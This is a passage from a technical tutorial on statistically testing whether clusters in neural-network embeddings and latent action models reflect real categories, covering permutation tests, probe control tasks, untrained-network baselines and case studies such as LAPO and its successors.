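The most common mistake is to cluster the vectors and then run an ordinary significance test for a difference between the clusters. Clustering makes the groups as different as possible, so the result is almost bound to be significant. For example, if you split 1,000 numbers from a single bell curve with standard deviation 1 at their mean, the halves have averages of about −0.80 and 0.80, and a standard deviation of 0.60 each. A t-test divides the difference of 1.60 by its standard error of 0.038 and gives a value of 42, where anything above 2 normally counts as significant.

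A positive silhouette score in the original space is weak evidence that groups outlined on a t-SNE map are real. t-SNE puts neighbours together, so the members of any patch on the map tend to be closer than average in the original space, even if the patch is an arbitrary piece of a continuum. Comparing the score with one from artificial Gaussian data corrects for this only if the analyst repeats every step on the artificial data, including making the map and outlining the groups. The need to repeat the outlining is a good reason to have a program do it.

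Splitting the data helps, but the t-test can still give a false positive. Suppose a researcher clusters half the vectors, assigns each remaining vector to its nearest cluster centre, and runs the t-test on those remaining vectors. The assignment again sorts the vectors by the quantity under test, so data from a single bell curve would still produce a huge t-value.

The researcher can cluster the first half of the vectors, draw a line through the two cluster centres, and record the position of each vector from the second half along that line, without assigning it to a group. If the groups are real, these positions should form two peaks with a valley between them. With two equal groups six standard deviations apart, a strip one standard deviation wide at the midpoint should contain about 6 of 1,000 held-out vectors. An even band with the same overall variance would have about 91 there, and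 a bell curve about 126. Hartigan's dip test, a standard test for whether a set of numbers has more than one peak, gives a p-value for this comparison and doesn't assume that data without groups are Gaussian.

The halves have to contain different episodes or players. Otherwise, neighbouring time steps could fall on both sides of the split and make the second half nearly a copy of the first. The test can also miss real groups. If one group surrounds another, as in the concentric clouds, no straight line shows a valley between them.

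Action embeddings have too few points for much of this testing. Half of 500 action types is only 250 vectors, and a group of four, such as the Marines and Medivacs, would have about two in each half. It makes more sense to split the matches instead, train a separate embedding on each half, choose the groups in one embedding and compute their silhouette score in the other. A group that arose from noise in one half of the matches should then score close to 0. However, a continuous range of similar actions would score above 0 in both embeddings, so large groups such as the StarCraft II races still need the Gaussian comparison. For a group of four, a researcher can show at most that the same four actions are one another's nearest neighbours in both embeddings.

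## Testing whether the groups match a category and come from training

A researcher who calls one group in the original vectors "attack" and another "defence" is claiming that the groups match this category (claim 3), and usually also that training produced the match (claim 4). To test claim 3, the researcher keeps the vectors fixed and compares the category with other labels, including random ones. To test claim 4, the researcher keeps the category fixed and compares the trained vectors with others, such as those of an untrained network.

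### How colouring misleads

Each hidden state from a recorded game can be labeled in dozens of ways, such as by player, level, minute, score or last move. If a researcher tries 20 unrelated labels and each has a 5% chance of looking convincing by luck, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. If the paper shows only the map colored by a convincing label, readers won't know that the researcher tried 19 others.

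Leaving categories out can have a similar effect. Suppose there are ten equally common categories. In six of them, 95% of the vectors have a nearest neighbour from the same category, and in the other four only 40% do, so the average is 73%. Omitting those four to make the figure clearer raises the average to at least 95%.

Unequal category sizes also make clusters harder to judge, because if 95% of the points have one colour, nearly every cluster on the map will look pure. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) labelled the tokens of Python programs by the number of brackets open at that point. Only 7 of the 16 possible values occurred in 2,000 chunks of code, and some of those were rare. Overall accuracy and balanced accuracy, which gives every value the same weight, differed by up to 0.55.

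Drawing order can also affect how mixed a cluster looks. Plotting programs often draw one category after another, with the last on top. If 500 red points are scattered among 5,000 blue ones and the program draws the red ones last, a dense cluster can look far redder than it is. Drawing the points in random order helps, as does a separate panel for each category with all other points in grey.

### Measuring the match

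The simplest measure that doesn't depend on the picture is nearest-neighbour label agreement, the share of vectors whose nearest neighbour in the original space has the same label. Its chance level depends on the sizes of the categories. If category c has n_c of the n vectors, random labels would agree with a probability of

Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

With 900 vectors in one category and 100 in the other, chance agreement is 82%, so an observed agreement of 82% would be no evidence that the groups match the categories. If we compute the agreement separately for each category and average the two, chance agreement falls to 50%.

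Neighbour agreement doesn't require groups. An even cloud with one label on the left and the other on the right scores close to 1. To compare a category with actual groups, we can count pairs of vectors. Let A be the number of pairs in the same group, B the number in the same category, S the number in both the same group and the same category, and T the number of all pairs. The adjusted Rand index is

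ARI = (S − AB/T) / [(A + B)/2 − AB/T]

AB/T is the expected value of S if the groups and categories were unrelated. The index is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random labels.

Homogeneity and completeness separate two ways of falling short. Both use entropy, the uncertainty in bits:

Homogeneity = 1 − H(category | group) / H(category)

Completeness = 1 − H(group | category) / H(group)

Homogeneity is 1 if every group contains only one category, and completeness is 1 if every category lies within one group. Suppose four equal categories each split into four equal groups. Each group contains only one category, so homogeneity is 1. With 16 equal groups, there are 4 bits of uncertainty about which group a point belongs to. Knowing its category still leaves four possible groups, or 2 bits, so completeness is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

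The table compares this case with the delivery robot from the first section, whose hidden states form a day group and a night group of 1,000 each. The robot carries a parcel in 800 of the daytime states and 200 of the night-time ones, and we can assume these parcel-carrying states are scattered at random within each group. The values for the first case apply when each group contains many vectors.

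| Measure | Four categories in 16 pure groups | Parcels in the day and night groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour agreement | 1 | 0.68 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Homogeneity | 1 | 0.28 |
| Completeness | 0.5 | 0.28 |

The adjusted Rand index is nearly the same in both cases, although the groups fit the category perfectly in one and reflect something else in the other. Homogeneity and completeness are therefore worth reporting as well. However, small groups are often pure by chance, which raises homogeneity. If we randomly divide 120 vectors from three equal categories into 40 groups of three, homogeneity averages 0.39.

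All of these measures should be computed in the original space. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) does this for scans of healthy people and patients with Alzheimer's disease. It uses k-means to divide the scans' 768-dimensional vectors into two groups and compares the groups with the diagnoses. It also reports these measures for the t-SNE plane, but only as a description.

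### Permutation tests and the choice of labels

A permutation test shows how much agreement to expect from chance:

1. Compute the agreement between the vectors, or their groups, and the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the vectors, so that each category keeps its size, and compute the agreement again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 999 times.
4. Count the shuffles that do at least as well as the real labels, add 1 and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

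A small p-value rules out luck but does not mean the match is strong. With 10,000 independent vectors in three equal categories, an agreement of 0.36 would easily pass the test, although chance gives 0.33.

If the researcher tried several labels, the test has to correct for the number of comparisons. Six labels at four layers of the network make 24 tests, and if these were independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 71%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.05/24, or about 0.0021. A p-value that low requires at least 479 shuffles.

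This correction is too strict if the labels overlap, as the minute of play and the number of units do. A better method keeps each vector's six labels together and shuffles these sets among the vectors, which preserves the relations between labels. For every shuffle, the researcher computes all 24 agreements, expresses each as a number of standard deviations above its average across shuffles, and keeps the largest. A label passes if its unshuffled agreement, expressed the same way, exceeds 95% of these largest values. Either method works only if the count includes the labels that the researcher tried and dropped. If nobody kept count, the researcher can choose the label using half of the episodes and test it on the other half.

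In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They used the standard analysis of the time, without correcting for multiple comparisons, and found "active" brain regions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) deliberately repeats this mistake with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. It compares the principal components of each layer with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components correlated with sentiment at the 5% level, but according to the paper, these correlations would probably not survive a correction.

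### Control tasks for probes

Linear probes need a further check because they learn from the labels. A flexible enough probe may learn the category on its own from vectors that merely identify each item. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this risk with ELMo, a 2018 language model, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes had to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred. Random tags have no grammatical pattern, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

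They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its 0.1-point advantage on parts of speech may therefore reflect a greater ability to memorise. With 10 hidden units, the network scored 97.2% on parts of speech and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

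ELMo's first and second layers ranked differently on accuracy and selectivity. With a linear probe, the first layer was slightly more accurate (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe to memorise.

Later work questioned whether random labels measure only the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through the language model's own prompt. The probe scored 74.48% on a random-label control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The model's representations may also help with random tags, since they identify the words. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead counting the bits needed to transmit the labels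 to someone who already has the vectors. A probe that has to memorise many labels gets a worse score on this measure, even if its final accuracy is high.

Neighbour agreement has no weights to fit, so it doesn't need a control task. A selective probe doesn't establish claim 4, because an untrained network might pass the same test. Hewitt and Liang presented control tasks as a complement to comparisons with random representations.

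### Episodes and time steps

Shuffling labels freely assumes that the vectors are independent, but successive hidden states are not. A network with memory computes each state from the previous one, and its input usually changes little from one step to the next.

This effect can be strong even when the state is only noise. Suppose each of the state's 256 numbers keeps 95% of its value at every step and receives fresh noise that holds the overall variance constant. The squared distance between two states k steps apart in the same episode is then, on average, 1 − 0.95^k times that between states from different episodes. Successive states are 22% as far apart as states from different episodes, and states 15 steps apart are 73% as far apart. In 256 dimensions, distances between states from different episodes vary by about 4%, so nearly all of a state's 30 nearest neighbours come from its own episode,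 and each episode forms a separate group.

Any label that stays constant throughout an episode would then have a neighbour agreement close to 1. Tossing a coin for each episode would produce the same result. There are three remedies, which work best together:

- **Sample states far apart.** In the example, the similarity falls below 5% after 59 steps, so a 200-step episode yields about four usable states. For a real network, the researcher can plot the average distance against the number of steps between states and see where it levels off.
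- **Ignore neighbours from the same episode.** Distance in time cannot remove a lasting feature such as a level's colour scheme. The measure should therefore use each state's nearest neighbour from a different episode.
- **Shuffle whole episodes.** If the label is constant within an episode, all of its states should receive the same new label. If the label changes during the episode, the researcher can give each episode the whole sequence of labels from another of the same length.

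The last remedy can reveal how little data there is. With six episodes, three in each category, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two labels in the real assignment gives the same agreement, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, even with 100,000 hidden states.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, accounted for both episodes and time in language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They copied single hidden states from this reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each state by whether the model then answered correctly, and trained linear probes to predict the label. Because states from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, they put all states from the same question in either the training set or the test set.

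States from early in the chain produced correct answers more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to test this. One control gave all states at the same position a fixed random label. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random unsuccessful one. Guessing scores 0.5. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged 0.836 over 25 tasks, while the controls averaged 0.615 and 0.552. Position therefore explains only a small part of the result.

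They also found that probes transferred better between tasks of the same type of reasoning (0.71) than between tasks of different types (0.65). To test this difference, they shuffled the types among the 25 tasks, because the 600 ordered pairs of tasks are not independent when they share a task. None of 100,000 shuffles produced as large a difference.

### Frequency, appearance and other rival labels

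Restricted shuffling can also test other rival explanations. In the robot example, the neighbour agreement for parcels is 0.68. Shuffling the parcel labels freely gives an average of 0.50, so the match looks highly significant. If we shuffle them only within the day group and within the night group, the average is also 0.68, so the difference between day and night can explain the apparent match.

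For action embeddings, the first alternative explanation to check is frequency. Common and rare actions can have vectors of different length or quality, and a category such as "train a unit" may contain mostly common actions. Dividing the actions into about ten frequency bands and shuffling labels only within each band preserves each category's mix of common and rare actions. Any agreement above the shuffled values must then come from something other than frequency.

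For models trained on images, a rival explanation is often that the clusters reflect the appearance of the scene. Jeong, Chun and Kim (2026) tested this in *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions*. Their robot model infers a vector from the change between two images, and they wanted these vectors to reflect the movement rather than the camera angle. They took 12,500 transitions seen from 25 angles and found the 50 nearest neighbours of each resulting vector. They then computed the entropy of the neighbours' camera angles and the entropy of their movements, which they had divided into ten classes. High entropy for the angles and low entropy for the movements would mean that the vectors group by movement.

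Before fine-tuning, their model had an entropy of 2.76 for camera angles included in training and 0.93 for movements. The researchers gave the maximums as 3.22 and 2.30. The first maximum is too strict a standard, because 50 random neighbours would not cover 25 angles evenly and would average only about 2.94. The angles were therefore well mixed, though not perfectly. UMAP maps of other models, coloured by camera angle, had separate clusters for some angles absent from training. The low entropy for movements isn't evidence of discovery, because the researchers used the true actions in training.

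If a rival label can be computed from the same inputs as the category, the best test uses cases where the two disagree. Jiang's networks read sequences of brackets and had to track how deeply they were nested. But the depth always equals the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so the match could come from counting. A follow-up experiment therefore tested for the contents of the stack (the list of brackets still open) at positions where the count gives no information about them. For example, the depth is 2 after both "([" and "[(", but the stacks differ.

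### Raw inputs, untrained networks and shuffled data

Even a match that passes these tests may have existed before training. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends comparing a trained model with its own random initialisation. It distinguishes surface patterns in the input data, patterns that reflect the model's processing, and patterns that exist mainly in the minds of the researchers. Three controls help to tell these apart, each repeating the whole analysis on different vectors with the same items, labels and measure.

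The first control compares the raw images pixel by pixel. If images of parcels already lie close together by this measure, the network didn't have to learn the distinction. But moving an object slightly can change thousands of pixels, so even if the parcel images lie far apart, the category may have been easy to extract.

An untrained network with the same architecture and random weights is often a stricter control, because layers that combine neighbouring pixels can make a category visible in the distances before any learning. The comparison needs several untrained networks because random weights vary. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes small networks by structures built from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. For one architecture, 5 of the 12 structures from untrained networks were larger than their trained counterparts, and sizes varied strongly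 between random seeds, so a comparison with a single untrained network could have given either result.

The third control is a network trained on shuffled data, and the shuffling method determines what it tests. Shuffling the StarCraft II actions across all matches preserves only their frequencies. Shuffling them within each player's record also preserves the division into races, since Terran actions still occur only with other Terran actions and those shared between races. To test the group of Marines, Marauders, Medivacs and Widow Mines, a researcher could swap actions between Terran players at the same minute of different matches. This keeps the usual timing of the actions but breaks up each player's combination of units. If the group still appears after retraining, the timing is enough to explain it.

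Only this third control is informative for Act2Vec. The method treats every action as an arbitrary symbol, so the raw inputs are all equally far apart, and the untrained action vectors are random numbers. Both would score at chance whatever caused the groups.

### A worked example with 120 actions

Suppose a network learns vectors for 120 actions in a game from each action's cost, range, duration and similar properties. Experts divide the actions into three equal categories: attack, defence and supply. In the trained network, 96 of the 120 actions have a nearest neighbour from the same category, an agreement of 0.80. Chance agreement is 39/119 = 0.33, because 39 of the 119 other actions share any given action's category.

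A permutation test would easily confirm the match, which supports claim 3. But when the researcher repeats the analysis on the raw descriptions, 90 actions have a neighbour from their own category, an agreement of 0.75. The trained vectors exceed chance by 0.47 and the raw descriptions by 0.42, about 90% as much. The trained vectors do reflect the category, but because the descriptions did too, the result does not show that the network discovered it.

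The remaining difference of 0.05 comes from a net gain of six actions. If training corrected 12 actions and spoiled 6, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.24. If it corrected 6 and spoiled none, the p-value is 0.03. These values are rough because neighbour relations overlap, and retraining the network with ten different seeds would give more convincing evidence. Even a reliable gain would support only the claim that training sharpened a distinction already present in the inputs.

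The other two controls can change the interpretation. The table gives four invented sets of results, all of which have an agreement of 0.80 after normal training.

| Raw inputs | Untrained network | Trained on shuffled data | Most likely source of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | The inputs |
| 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.73 | The architecture, which makes a hidden pattern in the inputs visible |
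| 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.77 | Training, but only on whatever the shuffle preserved, such as frequencies |
| 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.37 | Training on the pattern that the shuffle destroyed |

Only the last row supports claim 4 in the sense that most researchers intend.

### What untrained networks can already do

Published comparisons show that agreement in untrained networks is often well above chance. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, compares t-SNE maps of a network that tells cats from cars before and after training. It describes the untrained map as having no visible structure. Yet 62% of the points on it had a nearest neighbour of the same class, compared with 78% after training. If the classes were equally common, chance would be about 50%, so about 43% of the final agreement above chance existed before training. (The network also learned from class labels, so the match was never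 a discovery.)

*Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks through a Linear Lens* (2025) found that some handwritten digits, such as 0 and 6, were already partly separate on a t-SNE map from an untrained network. On the same map, the digit 1 formed several groups, apparently by writing style. Training made most classes more compact and separated them further.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) studies which features recur across image models. As controls, it repeats the analysis on random noise, on pixels and on untrained versions of 79 architectures. Even noise scored slightly above zero, because the method discards low scores before averaging. The untrained networks shared some structure with one another, but it differed strongly from what the trained networks had learned. Untrained networks can therefore have a pattern in common without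 having the one found after training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a formal test. It analyses the trained network and 100 randomly initialised copies in the same way, then computes the p-value as in a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled labels. With only 20 copies, the p-value can be below 0.05.

In the first experiment, linear probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from each layer of BERT. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from them. The other layers may still contain the information, because the input vectors for individual words already contain much of it, and it remains after passing through random layers.

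The paper's remaining experiment used probes on another language model, Pythia-160M, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. But here the random copies kept the trained input vectors, so the 45% may itself come from training, and the test isolates only what the later layers add.

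Methods that look for more detailed features have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features of which only a few are active at once. A language model writes an explanation of each feature, and a score measures how well the explanation identifies the text that activates it. The researchers applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, comparing each trained model with its original initialisation and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size.

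In many settings, the random networks scored similarly to the trained ones. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in larger ones. In a further control, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word's input vector, and in the largest model the scores fell close to chance. The method can therefore produce good explanations without a trained network, but it needs consistent inputs.

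A different measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how many different words or word fragments activated each feature. In the trained models this number rose in later layers, which fits the idea that features there are more abstract. In the random networks, most features still responded to only one or a few words or fragments in later layers. The researchers stress that sparse autoencoders may still capture what a trained model has learned, and that their result concerns only the average scores.

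The result may also depend on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study of chess models in which sparse autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that words already carry much of their meaning in a sparse form, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not appear in that form in the input.

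## A worked case: actions inferred from unlabelled video

A recording of a video game shows what happened on screen but not which buttons the player pressed. In *Learning to Act without Actions*, Schmidt and Jiang (2023) trained a model on such recordings, using a method they called LAPO (Latent Action Policies), and drew maps of the vectors it learned. They reported that in most of the games the clusters closely matched the player's true actions, although the model had never been given those actions. Many later models for robots and simulated worlds build on LAPO, so researchers have tested its cluster claim in more ways than most such claims.

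### How the model turns a change into a vector

LAPO trains two networks together. The inverse model receives the current frame and the next one, plus an earlier frame for context, and computes a vector called the latent action. The forward model receives the latent action and the same frames except the next one, which it has to predict. If o is the current frame, o′ the next frame, ô′ the prediction and z the latent action, then

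z = inverse(o, o′)

ô′ = forward(o, z)

Training reduces the squared difference between ô′ and o′. The true action appears nowhere in this objective.

The two networks could succeed trivially if the inverse model encoded the whole next frame in z and the forward model decoded it. LAPO makes this harder with vector quantisation, which replaces z with the nearest entry in a limited list of vectors, the codebook, before it reaches the forward model. With so few codes available, the inverse model has to use them for what the forward model can't predict from the earlier frames.

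Suppose a square moves one cell up, down, left or right on a plain grid. Given the current frame, only four next frames are possible, so four codes are enough for perfect prediction. The simplest arrangement gives each direction its own code, which is why the method could recover the true actions. But a code could also mean "up" in the left half of the grid and "down" in the right half. This arrangement would predict just as well, so its squared error would be the same. Schmidt and Jiang hoped that a limited codebook would push the model towards the simpler arrangement, because the model has to reuse the same codes everywhere in the game.

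A latent action also describes a visible effect, which may not match the button pressed. Pressing "left" against a wall looks the same as pressing nothing, and if a button takes three frames to have an effect, the latent action appears three frames after the press.

The codes may also have to represent anything else that changes unpredictably. If a lamp on the grid flickers at random, perfect prediction requires eight codes instead of four. If only four are available, the model tends to learn to use them for whatever reduces the error most, and a large lamp may affect the error more than a small square.

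### LAPO's maps of 16 games

Schmidt and Jiang used Procgen, a benchmark of 16 simple games with randomly generated levels. Their dataset of about 8 million frames came from expert agents that they had trained with rewards, so they knew the true action at every step. For each game, they drew a UMAP map of the vectors from before quantisation, with one point for each transition between frames, and coloured the points by the true action.

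In BigFish, Chaser, Dodgeball, Maze, Miner, Plunder and StarPilot, the latent actions formed well-defined clusters that matched the true actions. In other games, including Climber, CoinRun, FruitBot, Jumper and Ninja, the maps were more fragmented. The researchers noticed that this division roughly follows how much of the level is visible. In the fragmented group, the picture shows only the area around the character, so every step reveals something new at the edge. The forward model can't predict this new strip, so the latent action has to describe it as well as the movement, which gives "move right" many variants.

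The maps also depended on quantisation. When Schmidt and Jiang removed it, the BigFish map had four clusters for every true action, probably because the same action has different effects in different parts of the game. Counting those clusters would have given four times the true number of actions. Such a map can have high homogeneity but not high completeness.

The maps leave out no-ops, the moments when the agent did nothing, "for clarity". This could make the actions look better separated than they are. A no-op and a blocked move produce the same picture, so no-ops are likely to overlap with other actions.

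### Playing the games with inferred actions

Schmidt and Jiang had evidence besides the maps. They trained an agent to look at the current frame and predict the latent action that the inverse model had inferred from the expert's video. The agent imitates the expert, but its output is a vector that the game can't execute, so it needs a decoder to translate latent actions into button presses.

In one experiment, they trained a small decoder network on transitions with known actions. With fewer than 256 of these, the resulting agent reached about 44% of the expert's score, the same as an agent trained from scratch for 4 million steps. A decoder could hardly learn from so few examples if the vectors for "left" were scattered at random among the others. This result doesn't depend on UMAP, and it is much better evidence than the maps are that the latent actions match the true ones.

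With more labels, the scores rose but levelled off below those of agents that kept learning in the game. Schmidt and Jiang suggest that a latent action can stand for different true actions in different situations, like the code that means "up" on one side of the grid and "down" on the other. The decoder receives only the vector, so it can't distinguish between them.

In another experiment, the agent played each game and adjusted its last layers using both the true actions and the rewards. Within 4 million steps it matched the expert's performance on average, and it beat the expert in 9 of the 16 games. This is impressive for the method but weaker evidence about the clusters, because learning from rewards can repair a poor match between the clusters and the true actions. The agent also started with visual features learned from videos of expert play. Those videos can't fully explain the result,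 though, because ILPO, an older method that also infers latent actions from video, either collapsed or did no better than learning from scratch.

### When something else moves

In many Procgen games, the player causes much of the visible change. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, worked out what to expect when this isn't so. They replaced both networks with linear maps and assumed that each new frame is the old one plus two changes:

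o′ = o + q + ε

Here q is the change that the action causes and ε is everything else, such as a person walking past. The inverse model computes z = Co + Do′ and the forward model predicts ô′ = Ao + Bz, where A, B, C and D are matrices that the model learns. Substituting the first two equations into the third and subtracting o′ gives the prediction error:

ô′ − o′ = (A + BC + BD − I)·o + (BD − I)·(q + ε)

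where I is the identity matrix. If the current frame is uncorrelated with the changes, training can choose A so that the first term disappears. The second term remains. BD squeezes the total change q + ε into the few numbers of z and expands it again, and the best way to do that is PCA. The latent action therefore keeps the directions in which the frames change most, whether or not the agent caused the change.

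For example, suppose z is a single number, the agent's movement has a variance of 1, and a passer-by moves in an unrelated direction with a variance of 4. Recording the agent's movement in z leaves an error of 4, while recording the passer-by's leaves an error of 1, so training will make z record the passer-by. If the passer-by steps either left or right in each frame, z forms two perfect clusters that have nothing to do with the agent's action.

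Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with eight-dimensional actions and eight-dimensional outside influences. When the outside influences were half as strong as the actions, the latent action captured the actions first. When they were twice as strong, it captured the outside influences first, and z included them whatever its size. Independent noise in every part of the frame did little harm because it adds the same variance in all directions, which leaves their order unchanged.

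The analysis also identifies a problem that can occur without any outside movement. If an expert always moves right in a certain corridor, the forward model can learn to predict that move from the current frame, so the latent action doesn't need to record it. In the simulations, the more predictable the behaviour, the less information the latent action contained about the true action. LAPO's videos came from experts, so this could have weakened its clusters.

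The latent action z can also contain part of the current frame without affecting the predictions, because the matrix A can subtract it. The latent actions may then form groups by scene even though the model predicts perfectly. In the linear model, this freedom disappears if the inverse and forward models receive differently altered versions of the frames, similar to the random crops that some image models use.

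### Moving backgrounds and shaking cameras

In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025), Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues tested LAPO with simulated bodies that run, hop or walk. They recorded 5,000 runs for each of four tasks, once against a still background and once with a shaking camera, changing colours and videos playing behind the body. They made these distractions as strong as possible while still letting an agent that imitated the true actions match the expert. They judged the latent actions by training linear probes to predict the true actions from them. The true actions were continuous controls rather than a few buttons.

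The distractions made LAPO's latent actions much worse. Quantisation had simplified the Procgen maps, but here it lowered the quality of the latent actions even with a still background. Removing it helped a great deal in that case but hardly at all with distractions. A codebook may suit buttons better than continuous controls. But Nikulin and colleagues suspect a more general reason, that a model with a narrow bottleneck may encode the background in preference to the action if the background explains the changes between frames more easily.

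The modified model, LAOM, has a much wider bottleneck, with latent actions of 8,192 numbers instead of 128. It also predicts features of the next frame instead of its pixels and learns from frames up to ten steps apart. Together with random image changes, these modifications improved the probe's results eightfold, but they at most doubled the scores of the agents trained on the latent actions. Those agents were only slightly better than agents that imitated the few labelled actions.

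The difference between these two results matters for maps because a probe can find the true action in 8,192 numbers even if most of them describe the background. A neighbour-based map doesn't prioritise the action, so its clusters may follow the background instead. A good probe score is therefore little help in predicting what such a map will show, and the map is little help in predicting the probe score.

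LAOM improved far more when the researchers used true actions during its training. With labels for 2.5% of the data, the agents' performance rose 4.2-fold on average, to almost half that of agents with all the labels. In these tests, the method needed some labels to work well. The versions trained without labels still benefited from them indirectly, because the researchers chose the settings that gave the best probe results. They say this is usually impossible in practice and describe the results as an upper bound.

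### Clusters as a sign of failure

An outline of the agent can indicate what matters in a video without labels. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing image segmentation model to outline the agent in each frame, given a box around the agent in the first frame. Its model, MaskLAM, counts prediction errors only inside this outline, so describing the background in the latent action does not help.

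They drew UMAP maps for a simulated running cheetah with a moving background and coloured the points by one component of the true action. LAPO's map had tangled clusters that did not clearly correspond to the action. MaskLAM's map had no such clusters, and the colour changed smoothly from one end to the other. Because the cheetah's controls are continuous, we should expect good latent actions to form a smooth band. Clusters are a warning sign here, so someone who looked only for separate groups would have wrongly preferred LAPO.

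The linear probe results were consistent with the colours. Averaged over four tasks with distractions, probes on LAPO's vectors left 51% of the variance in the true actions unexplained, compared with 21% for MaskLAM. With a still background, the figures were 30% and 20%. So even with distractions, LAPO's vectors held about half of the information about the true actions by this measure, though little of it was visible on the cheetah map.

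Probe error only partly predicted performance in the tasks. With distractions, agents trained on MaskLAM's latent actions reached 38% of the expert's score, compared with 8% for LAPO. A version of LAOM trained with action labels reached 57%, although its probe error was slightly higher than MaskLAM's. Fechner and colleagues suggest that training with labels produces vectors that remain more reliable when the agent departs from the expert's behaviour.

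### Swapping the robot in the next frame

A latent action can also fail by encoding what the next frame looks like instead of the change that led to it. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect this in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*. The forward model has to reproduce everything in the next frame, including new details that the action didn't cause. Only the latent action can supply those details, so minimising the error requires the latent action to include them. The researchers prove this for the linear case.

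They then tested a trained model called LAPA on videos of real robot arms. A second dataset shows the same movements with a different, simulated robot in place of the original. This gave them two versions of each transition, with the same action and different robots. They compared three predictions:

- **Original:** infer the latent action from the two original frames and apply it to the original current frame.
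- **Replacement:** do the same with the two frames that show the replacement robot.
- **Swap:** infer the latent action from the original current frame and the *replacement* next frame, then apply it to the original current frame.

If the latent action described only the movement, the images predicted after the swap should still have shown the original robot in its new position. Instead, they looked like the replacement robot.

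The researchers measured similarity by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale on which a drop of 10 decibels (dB) means ten times the squared error. The prediction made with the swap scored 7.3 dB lower against the original next frame than the ordinary prediction for the original robot did, which is roughly five times the squared error. It scored only 1.9 dB lower against the replacement next frame than the ordinary prediction for the replacement robot did.

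These two drops are measured from different baselines. The ordinary prediction was 1.4 dB worse for the replacement robot than for the original, so the swapped prediction was 7.3 − (1.4 + 1.9) = 4.0 dB closer to the replacement frame than to the original one. The latent action clearly carried information about the robot's appearance.

It is less clear how much this happens in ordinary videos. Robots don't change bodies between two frames, so the inverse model had to describe a change it had never encountered. The small drop of 1.4 dB shows that the replacement images are not a problem by themselves, but it doesn't measure how well the model handles a mixed pair. In normal training, the forward model can take the robot's appearance from the current frame, so there is much less need for the latent action to include it.

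Nikulin and colleagues saw no evidence that their models copied the next frame, and they thought such copying unlikely when images are detailed. They studied different models and data, so both findings may be right. A less artificial version of the test would take the mismatched frame from the same scene with the same robot and change only something that often changes by itself, such as the lighting.

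Lee and colleagues also used the idea as a training method. The model infers a latent action from one version of a scene and must use it to predict the next frame in another version. On a small grid with random pixels in the bottom row, the ordinary model encoded those pixels more as they became stronger. The model trained across versions encoded little of them, and its latent actions stayed consistent.

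### How papers from 2026 present their maps

Several 2026 papers, including *Segment to Focus*, still show UMAP plots of latent actions. Some choose the points more carefully or also test what the vectors contain.

In *Reconstructing Is Not Acting*, Fu, Shi and colleagues (2026) returned to Procgen with a model called ACT-LAM. For each game they plotted 10,000 transitions, 2,500 each for left, right, up and down. With equal counts, nearest neighbours would match by chance only 25% of the time, so a common action couldn't make the clusters look pure. On BigFish, the four directions again formed distinct clusters. But the researchers included only games with enough examples of all four directions, and they left out no-ops and all other actions. The maps therefore show only whether the four directions separate, which is easier than separating everything a player can do.

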